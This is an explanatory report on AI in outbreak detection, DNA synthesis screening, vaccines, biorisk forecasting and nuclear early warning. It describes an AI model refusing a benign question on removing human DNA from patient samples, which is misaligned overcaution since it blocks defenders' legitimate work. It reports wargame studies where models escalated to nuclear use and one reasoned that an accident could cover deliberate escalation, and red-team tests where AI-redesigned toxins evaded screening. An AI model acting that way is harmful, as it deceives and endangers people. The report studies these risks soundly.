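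Uganda did much better with the same virus. According to *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026), it took six days to detect the outbreak, less than one day to notify the authorities and two days to complete the first response, against international targets of seven days, one day and seven days. By 8 July it had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them infected inside the country. Containment is easier when most cases come from abroad, and the health ministry was largely reviewing its own work. But of 41 earlier events in five countries, only 54% met the detection target.

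A community leader alerted Uganda's head of health services to the outbreak, which no AI system had detected. Officials had already heard informally of suspected cases across the border.

Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office says that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak five days sooner would mean about a third as many infections. But the typical detection time can improve while a few outbreaks still go unnoticed for weeks, and those have the most time to grow.

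### Finding a new virus in sewage

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody thought to test for. When the sample is sewage, staff at a treatment plant typically collect it over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the viruses, extracts their genetic material and runs it through a sequencing machine, which produces hundreds of millions of short sequences called reads. Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes and sets most of the reads aside, since sewage is full of bacteria and plant viruses. It flags reads that match a dangerous virus or differ from a known one in a suspicious way.

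A virus unlike any known one won't match anything in the database, but software can track sequences from week to week and flag any whose counts keep growing by the same factor. With a doubling time of three days, a sequence grows about fivefold a week, so successive weekly samples might contain 1, 5, 25 and 128 reads of it. Seasonal viruses also grow like this for a while, and analysts still have to work out what a flagged sequence belongs to.

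In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how many people would have to catch a virus before this method detected it. They combined sewage data from earlier studies with infection figures for the same places and times. When 1% of a population catches the COVID-19 virus in a week, the virus accounts for between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion sequencing reads, depending on the study. They counted a virus as detected once 100 reads came from it, and used three of the studies to calculate the yearly cost of reaching that threshold at one site.

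| Virus and method | Detection after 1% have caught it | Detection after 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, all material | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, all material | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, detecting an outbreak at 0.01% infected rather than 1% means finding it at 100 infections instead of 10,000, which is about 20 days earlier if infections double every three days. Detecting a virus like the COVID-19 virus 20 days earlier costs at least an extra $1.8 million per site per year without enrichment. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. The very wide range for the COVID-19 virus probably comes from differences in sewers and laboratory methods, so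 careful laboratory work could save more money than buying extra sequencing.

Enrichment uses molecular probes to capture chosen viruses before sequencing. It is by far the cheapest way to find a virus like the COVID-19 virus, but the panel has probes for only about 40 respiratory viruses, and Grimm and colleagues warn that this may make the method less sensitive to unknown ones. Enrichment is therefore better suited to detecting known viruses than new ones.

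The CASPER network already sequences sewage on a large scale in the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 sites in nine states that cover 13 million people, about 4% of the population. Each sample gets about a billion pairs of reads. Based on Grimm and colleagues' estimates, a weekly sample of that size would detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after roughly 0.4% to 1.7% of local people had caught it, if the laboratory matched the two more sensitive studies. With the least sensitive method, sequencing would never produce 100 reads of the virus.

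CASPER has done better than this with familiar viruses. It once detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, according to SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that helps run the network. A few reads are enough to identify a virus that is already in the database, but identifying a new one takes more evidence. SecureBio had counted 21 measles detections by March 2026, but it does not know how many cases the network missed.

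Sequencing can also prevent false alarms. In November 2025 the network found mumps downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States does not use, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. If the network had used a simpler test for mumps, health officials might have started looking for an outbreak.

Conventional software does most of the analysis, but frontier AI has taken over part of it. SecureBio gives the flagged reads to general-purpose models, along with a search tool and written criteria, and the models decide the clear cases. This has cut the human reviewers' workload by about 80%. SecureBio does not report how often the models wrongly dismiss a read. That error rate matters more than the time saved, because a new virus might first appear as one odd fragment.

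Speed and location also limit the method. CASPER's fastest time from taking a sample to notifying a health department is seven days, long enough for an outbreak to grow fivefold. SecureBio hopes to reach three days. Sewage sampling needs sewers, which rural areas such as Mongbwalu often lack. Sampling aircraft waste could cover travellers from places without a sampling site. In a trial with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, SecureBio's preliminary finding was that human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads in aircraft waste than in city sewage.

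### Does an earlier warning bring earlier action?

Noura Al Ghaithi, a senior health official in Abu Dhabi, writes in TechRadar's *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak* that an app for health workers in Zambia pointed to a cholera outbreak months before confirmed cases. She gives no data, and the app's developer won a competition launched by her government's health initiative. But she concedes that "earlier detection achieves little unless it leads to earlier action."

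Sceptics can go further and argue that late detection is rarely what delays a response. Wuhan supports their argument, because local doctors and officials knew of the cluster before any foreign system did, and the authorities responded to Li's warning by summoning him. Some responses were slow even after the evidence was firm, and WHO's European region did not begin surveillance until 15 days after China shared the genetic sequence. If cases double every three days, they increase 32-fold in that time.

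In the Ituri outbreak, detection took much longer than the political response. The virus spread for about three weeks or more before the first alert, and confirming it took another ten days. Once the laboratory had identified the virus, Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks the same day, and WHO declared an international emergency a day later. Sequencing the first samples on the spot could have identified Bundibugyo without anyone having to guess which test to use.

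Better evidence can considerably shorten the time needed to confirm an outbreak, which lets officials who want to act move fast. It helps much less when officials want to hide an outbreak, although a detection system outside their control makes hiding it harder. Better evidence also can't replace the capacity to respond. In Ituri, fighting kept health workers from following up contacts, and several contacts fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. Uganda could react within days because it had spent nearly two decades building laboratories and response teams for outbreaks like this.

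Scientists are also still unsure how a signal in sewage relates to the number of people infected, and according to Brown University, this uncertainty can keep officials from using the data. A government cannot reasonably close an airport over a few strange sequencing reads, but it can agree in advance on cheaper steps, as astronomers did for asteroids. For example, whenever several health workers die of an unexplained fever and the standard tests are negative, a laboratory could automatically sequence the samples. Most of these checks would find a familiar disease, and each would require paying for a courier and a sequencing run.

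## Blocking engineered pathogens and speeding up vaccines

Surveillance finds an outbreak only after people have fallen ill. To defend against an engineered pathogen, companies that make DNA to order can also refuse to supply its parts, and vaccine developers can try to protect people before it spreads widely. AI can help with both, but it can also help people make the pathogen. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's protective uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

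### How DNA suppliers check orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the molecule. Each letter in the sequence stands for a nucleotide, one unit of the DNA chain. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The order is therefore one of the few chances for an outsider to see what a customer may be planning to make.

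The supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Screening is another search for a rare event, so most alarms will be false. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 10,000 innocent orders, many of them from vaccine researchers who need parts of dangerous viruses. This is manageable because suppliers first respond to an alarm by asking the customer a few questions. But the checks cost money and delay some orders, so a supplier that skips them may win customers from those that don't.

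Many suppliers follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. National laws would only partly help. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and one lax supplier anywhere can undo the work of the others.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology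 (NIST) has verified. The policy also requires benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

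### Testing the software against AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software checks sequences for resemblance to known threats. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI protein-design tools might therefore produce a dangerous protein that the software does not recognise.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues sent AI-generated variants of ricin, a plant toxin, to four DNA companies. Virtually all the variants passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

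*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed in *Science*. Working with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, Microsoft researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the software (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). Thousands went undetected (Microsoft, 2025). The developers then updated their software, and in a second test it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences (GlobalSpec).

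The 97% applies only to the sequences the team considered most dangerous, so it cannot be compared with the thousands missed earlier to calculate the improvement. It is also unclear how many of the missed 3% would do any harm, because the variants were computer predictions and some might not work as proteins at all.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated systems, using short fragments of redesigned proteins. Two systems reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, which is better than the US framework's standard. The other two improved after upgrades, but Horvitz still considers new approaches urgent.

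All these tests started from proteins that scientists already knew to be dangerous. Outside experts quoted by the Science Media Centre say harmful proteins that nobody has catalogued are a greater challenge. To catch those, software would have to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it looks like. AI may make such predictions possible, but developers would have few known examples to measure the detection rate with.

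### What AI can shorten in vaccine development

If an engineered pathogen gets past these checks, people will need a vaccine quickly. In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The history of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine gives an idea of which steps take the most time.

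| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after China shared the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles the design | 13 January | 1 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 64 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 197 |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 341 |

An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved Moderna one day out of 341 on its COVID-19 vaccine. But Moderna could design the vaccine that fast only because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They already knew which protein to use as the antigen, the part of a pathogen that a vaccine presents to the immune system, and how to keep it in the right shape. With a less familiar virus, this work could take months or years, and AI could save much more time.

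AI can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, suggest which parts of it the immune system should target and propose changes that keep it stable. The Belfer Center also lists more efficient design of messenger RNA, the molecule in Moderna's vaccine that carries the instructions for making the antigen. AI could also help design antibodies, proteins that bind to a pathogen, which doctors can give as a drug that works before a vaccine would. In 2025 Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University used a team of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the COVID-19 virus. Two of them bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests, which is a useful start, but they are still far from being a treatment.

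Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm because laboratory tests follow. In ScienceAlert's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes AI output that researchers will test from AI-generated data that they use as evidence. A bad drug candidate fails in an experiment, but invented data can make a useless drug look effective, which is a good reason not to replace trial volunteers with simulated ones.

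Trials take most of the time, and AI can do little about it. Researchers measure a vaccine's efficacy as

efficacy = 1 − (infection rate with vaccine ÷ infection rate without it)

and to do so they have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 volunteers in two equal groups. By the main analysis 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94%. More volunteers would have shortened the wait, but everyone still needed two doses four weeks apart and time to build up immunity.

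A trial of this size also reveals only fairly common side effects. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one person in 5,000. Vaccinating a billion people could still cause up to 200,000 cases.

AI is more promising for paperwork. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it doing so in the laboratory. These are opinions about the industry in general, not measurements of vaccine projects. Faster paperwork would help a developer reach the 100-day goal, but production and delivery would remain slow. If factories make 100 million doses a week, making two doses each for four billion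 people would take 80 weeks.

The 100-day goal therefore depends mostly on preparation. Developers can take a prototype vaccine for each virus family through early trials in advance, then swap in the new antigen when an outbreak occurs. Regulators could allow emergency use based on volunteers' antibody levels while a larger trial continues. AI could help choose the prototypes, but somebody has to pay for testing them. The Bundibugyo virus still had no vaccine in 2026, probably not mainly for lack of design ideas, since scientists had identified it in 2007 and the licensed vaccine for another Ebola species showed which protein to use.

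Even a 100-day vaccine needs help from other measures. Suppose 1,000 people have the virus when work on the vaccine starts. If control measures slow the doubling time to 14 days, about 140,000 people will have caught it after 100 days. At that rate, everyone would have caught it by day 341. If infections double every three days, even a 100-day vaccine would come too late.

### How likely is an engineered epidemic?

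The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Its paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates for 2028. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean if the same risk persisted for ten years.

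| Assumption | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards would nearly cancel the added risk, but they are demanding. AI developers would have to keep private the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of their most capable models, and prevent users from tricking those models into giving dangerous help. Major economies would have to require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

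Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean the risk is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 experts and forecasters that still produced a median of 0.3%, though it had different participants and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps people take a benchmark less seriously once AI has passed it. The participants also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

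*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk of epidemics caused by a lone attacker only. It estimates that the yearly risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of the other steps in an attack also found that AI helped. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. Both that toll and the 100,000 deaths in the institute's survey are below Cernev's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 10 million deaths.

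In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Being unable to rule out this risk is weaker than having evidence for it, and much of the evidence came from written tests.

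One of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test in the institute's survey. Experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Novices with AI help scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored without them.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps in a real laboratory, using an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off.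 The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the outcome.

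The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the team chose this analysis after seeing the data. Given these results, a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

One explanation for why AI helped so little is Olvera's argument, in *Tacit Knowledge*, that laboratory work depends on skills people learn from practice and mentors. Even moving small amounts of liquid can take a student dozens of attempts. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits her argument because videos show how a technique looks.

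The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 29 of them used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. Some of the increase may come from selection, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at lab work.

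Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, but they did not test any new novices. If they are right, the trial's result is already out of date, although better advice would remove only one of the two obstacles.

The trial slightly reassured forecasters. Among the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' survey again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. They expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026. That forecast may be unreliable, because they had overestimated AI's effect in the laboratory and participants in the institute's earlier survey had underestimated its progress on the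 written test.

### When protection can outpace misuse

An attacker has to succeed at every step, from obtaining the genetic material to producing and spreading the virus, so defenders may need to block only one. Blocking the first step depends on every DNA supplier being careful, because a single lax company can be enough for an attacker to get the material.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 1%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the total rises to about 8%, so modest help at every step leads to a large overall increase. A screening system that blocks nine out of ten attempts at one step would bring the total back below 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how screening could offset much of AI's help to attackers. Screening has to cover nearly every supplier, because an attacker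 who finds one that doesn't screen again has an 8% chance of success.

Screening is not yet that complete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, barely meeting both targets would leave more than a quarter of all suppliers unable to stop a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from identifying those suppliers.

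Who learns of a weakness first also matters. The Microsoft team found the flaw in screening software in 2023, worked with suppliers on a fix and published the full study two years later. This gave defenders a head start, which they would not have had if someone else had found the flaw first and kept it quiet.

Safeguards on AI models are harder to make complete, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. The survey's 0.4% estimate was based on the assumption that frontier models would stay closed. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* compared six models' answers to a question about removing human DNA from patient samples, a technique that helps laboratories find pathogens. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The others all answered, and an expert scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and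 the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%.

This example shows that a safeguard can block a defender while leaving the same information available elsewhere. It was one question with one grader, and it does not show that open-weight models would give equally good help with something dangerous. AI developers could block fewer defenders by copying DNA suppliers, who ask who the customer is and what the order is for before deciding whether to refuse it.

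## The false missile alarm of 1983 and AI in nuclear early warning

A false warning of nuclear attack is far more dangerous than a false outbreak alert, which leads to an unnecessary courier trip and sequencing run. A government that believes the warning may launch its own missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them, so the false warning alone could cause a global catastrophe. The government would have about half an hour to decide, and often less.

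*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that military planners were already discussing AI for managing nuclear forces during the Cold War. The paper considers AI in or around nuclear weapons much more likely to lead to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons such as drones. Much of the debate is theoretical, but the false alarms of the Cold War provide some facts to test it against.

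### Five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and his screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The system then reported four more, and the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

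The satellites belonged to a system named Oko, which detected the heat of rocket exhaust. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. That night, a few days after the autumn equinox, the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software misidentified the reflections as rockets.

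Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. They would inform the general staff, who would inform Yuri Andropov, the seriously ill Soviet leader. Petrov had been trained to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, but the system showed only five. Colleagues watching the satellites' optical images saw no rockets. He also knew that Oko had entered service only about a year earlier and still had faults. But relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov reported a false alarm, which he later called a 50-50 guess at best.

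Ground radar could have shown whether the attack was real, but only later in the missiles' flight. Radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, and a missile at the top of its arc, about 1,200 km up, comes into view at a distance of about 4,000 km. By then it has covered roughly half its route. If Soviet leaders had waited for radar, they would have had 10 to 15 minutes left.

How close this came to war is disputed. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered a launch on evidence from only one system. Still, if Petrov had reported a real attack, a sick leader and his generals would have been under enormous pressure for a quarter of an hour, with no new evidence to relieve it.

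The United States had its own near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

| Alarm | Cause | Main evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data from a training exercise appeared on live displays | Radars and satellites had detected nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A 46-cent computer chip failed | The number of missiles kept changing, and the sensors had detected nothing |
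| 26 September 1983 | Clouds reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor | Only five missiles, and none in the optical images |

In 1979, a false alarm led the US military to launch fighters and the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. In 1980, another led bomber crews to start their engines. Both times the fault was in the computers that passed on the data, so officers could ask the radar and satellite stations what they had detected. Petrov had a harder problem, because the false warning came from the satellite itself and the radars could not yet detect anything.

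### What AI might have added

One proposal is to have AI combine data from many sensors. This could help when the information exists but is scattered, as it was in 1979 and 1980, though telephone calls cleared up the 1979 alarm in about six minutes. In 1983 there was less to combine, because the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon, and no software could have changed that. A second satellite with a different view would have helped more than AI, because the clouds would not have reflected sunlight into both sensors at once. The Soviet Union later added satellites in another orbit.

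Software could also have used Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence that Petrov did have. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would start with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. Seeing five missiles then cuts the odds of an attack fiftyfold, so someone who started at 50-50 would end at about 2%. But the one-in-100 figure would have been a guess, because nobody had seen a nuclear first strike, and an enemy might have fired a handful of missiles to kill the leadership before the main attack.

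Recognising known causes of false alarms is a more promising use for a narrow model. The positions of the Sun and the satellites are predictable, and weather images show the clouds, so a model could warn the duty officer when reflections were likely over a particular missile field. But Oko's short record contained few examples of reflections near an equinox, and a model trained on it might also have missed this one. Engineers could have simulated the reflections, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

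The third hope is that AI would give leaders more time, but it could save only a little by interpreting the alarm faster. Petrov needed just a few minutes to do that, and the best new evidence had not yet arrived. If a machine had passed the alarm to Andropov in ten seconds, he would have gained a few minutes, but nobody could have told him anything useful in that time.

Leaders have more time to decide when they are confident that they can retaliate after an attack, because they don't need to launch on a warning. The Soviet Union had submarines for this, and in the mid-1980s it added Perimeter, a partly automated system that could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait. This example complicates the case for keeping machines well away from nuclear weapons, though Perimeter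 still had officers in the launch chain, and a fault in such a system could be disastrous.

### What could go wrong

Garcia (2026) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that AI in nuclear command could produce more false alarms, open new routes for cyberattacks, shorten the time for decisions and weaken countries' confidence that they could strike back. She also warns that these systems can behave unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover.

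For nuclear early warning, the training data contain no real attacks, only missile tests, space launches and simulations. The false alarm of 1979 shows one way a model trained on such data could fail. The data on the displays came from an exercise, so they looked just as American planners imagined a Soviet attack would look. A model trained on simulated attacks would probably have identified them as an attack with great confidence. The sensors had detected no missiles, which disproved the attack, so a useful model would need access to the original sensor readings and not only to the summary on the display.

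If the same model interpreted every sensor, a flaw in it could make several sensors appear to agree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. One satellite's five false launch reports were a mild version of the problem, because each extra report looked like further evidence of an attack.

Nobody tried to deceive Petrov, so the 1983 alarm is weak evidence about deliberate deception. A third party or a hacker might have reasons to fake an attack. A country planning a real attack would have no reason to set off its enemy's alarms, but it might try to make its launch look like a familiar kind of false alarm. If it knew that a model discounted bright spots near the equinox, for example, it could attack then. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a rule for dismissing false alarms can also help an attacker disguise a real launch.

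Deciding faster is harmful when it means skipping a check. Garcia fears that leaders could feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. In 1983 the check was Petrov, and a system that sent alarms straight to Soviet leaders would have bypassed the one person who knew both how the satellites worked and how they failed.

Fear of losing the ability to retaliate has a more indirect effect. If AI helped one country track another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give it a stronger reason to launch on a warning. This could happen before the tracking worked, since governments keep such abilities secret and rivals tend to assume the worst. Soviet leaders in 1983 already feared a surprise attack, and more doubt that their missiles would survive one would have made them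 less willing to wait for radar to confirm a warning.

### Automation bias and a Chinese ship

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Petrov is the usual example of someone who resisted it, but he had unusual advantages. He was an engineer, he had specific reasons to distrust the new system, and the number of missiles it reported made no sense to him. His scepticism would have been much harder to defend if the screen had shown 500 missiles. People also remember him because he was right, and one officer's good judgement doesn't show how most officers would behave.

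A recent false alarm went further before anyone checked it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst with Special Operations Command had given a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result.

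That second use may have done as much damage as the first. It turned a chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust, as the news agency Report (2026) notes in its summary of CNN's story. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report's origin and found the mistake. The exercise data of 1979 misled people similarly, because they appeared on the same displays as real warnings.

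The story rests on unnamed sources, four of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. There is no official confirmation, as neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as a real doomsday scenario that the technology industry neglects in favour of imaginary ones. But the claim that it "almost started a war" comes from one source, and a boarding would still have had to escalate through several steps before anyone considered nuclear weapons. The episode is better evidence about automation bias, because officials had time to question the report before any boarding and nearly failed to do so, whereas an apparent missile attack would have left them only minutes.

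Some intelligence officials also told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Automation bias may therefore come more from workload than from gullibility. An analyst who checks every claim by hand saves little time by using a chatbot.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each controlled all eight countries in an invented world, playing three scenarios ten times each. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the game was simple.

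*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

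Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The game against itself counts as two appearances, so each model has 14. The table shows the share of those appearances in which the model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
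| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The models therefore used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of 42 appearances, about three quarters. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts, so it is not the rate of nuclear use. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents caused GPT-5.2's two cases, although it had chosen drastic nuclear actions just before each one.

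GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of the games with one. Early warning always involves a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in a test without one may not stay restrained under time pressure. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

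No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Threats rarely led opponents to de-escalate. After a nuclear-level action, opponents did so only a quarter of the time.

The accidents in these games most resemble the problem of 1983, because the opponent saw an aggressive act and could not tell whether anyone had intended it. Players sometimes made this worse. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation, whereas a human leader might have called to explain.

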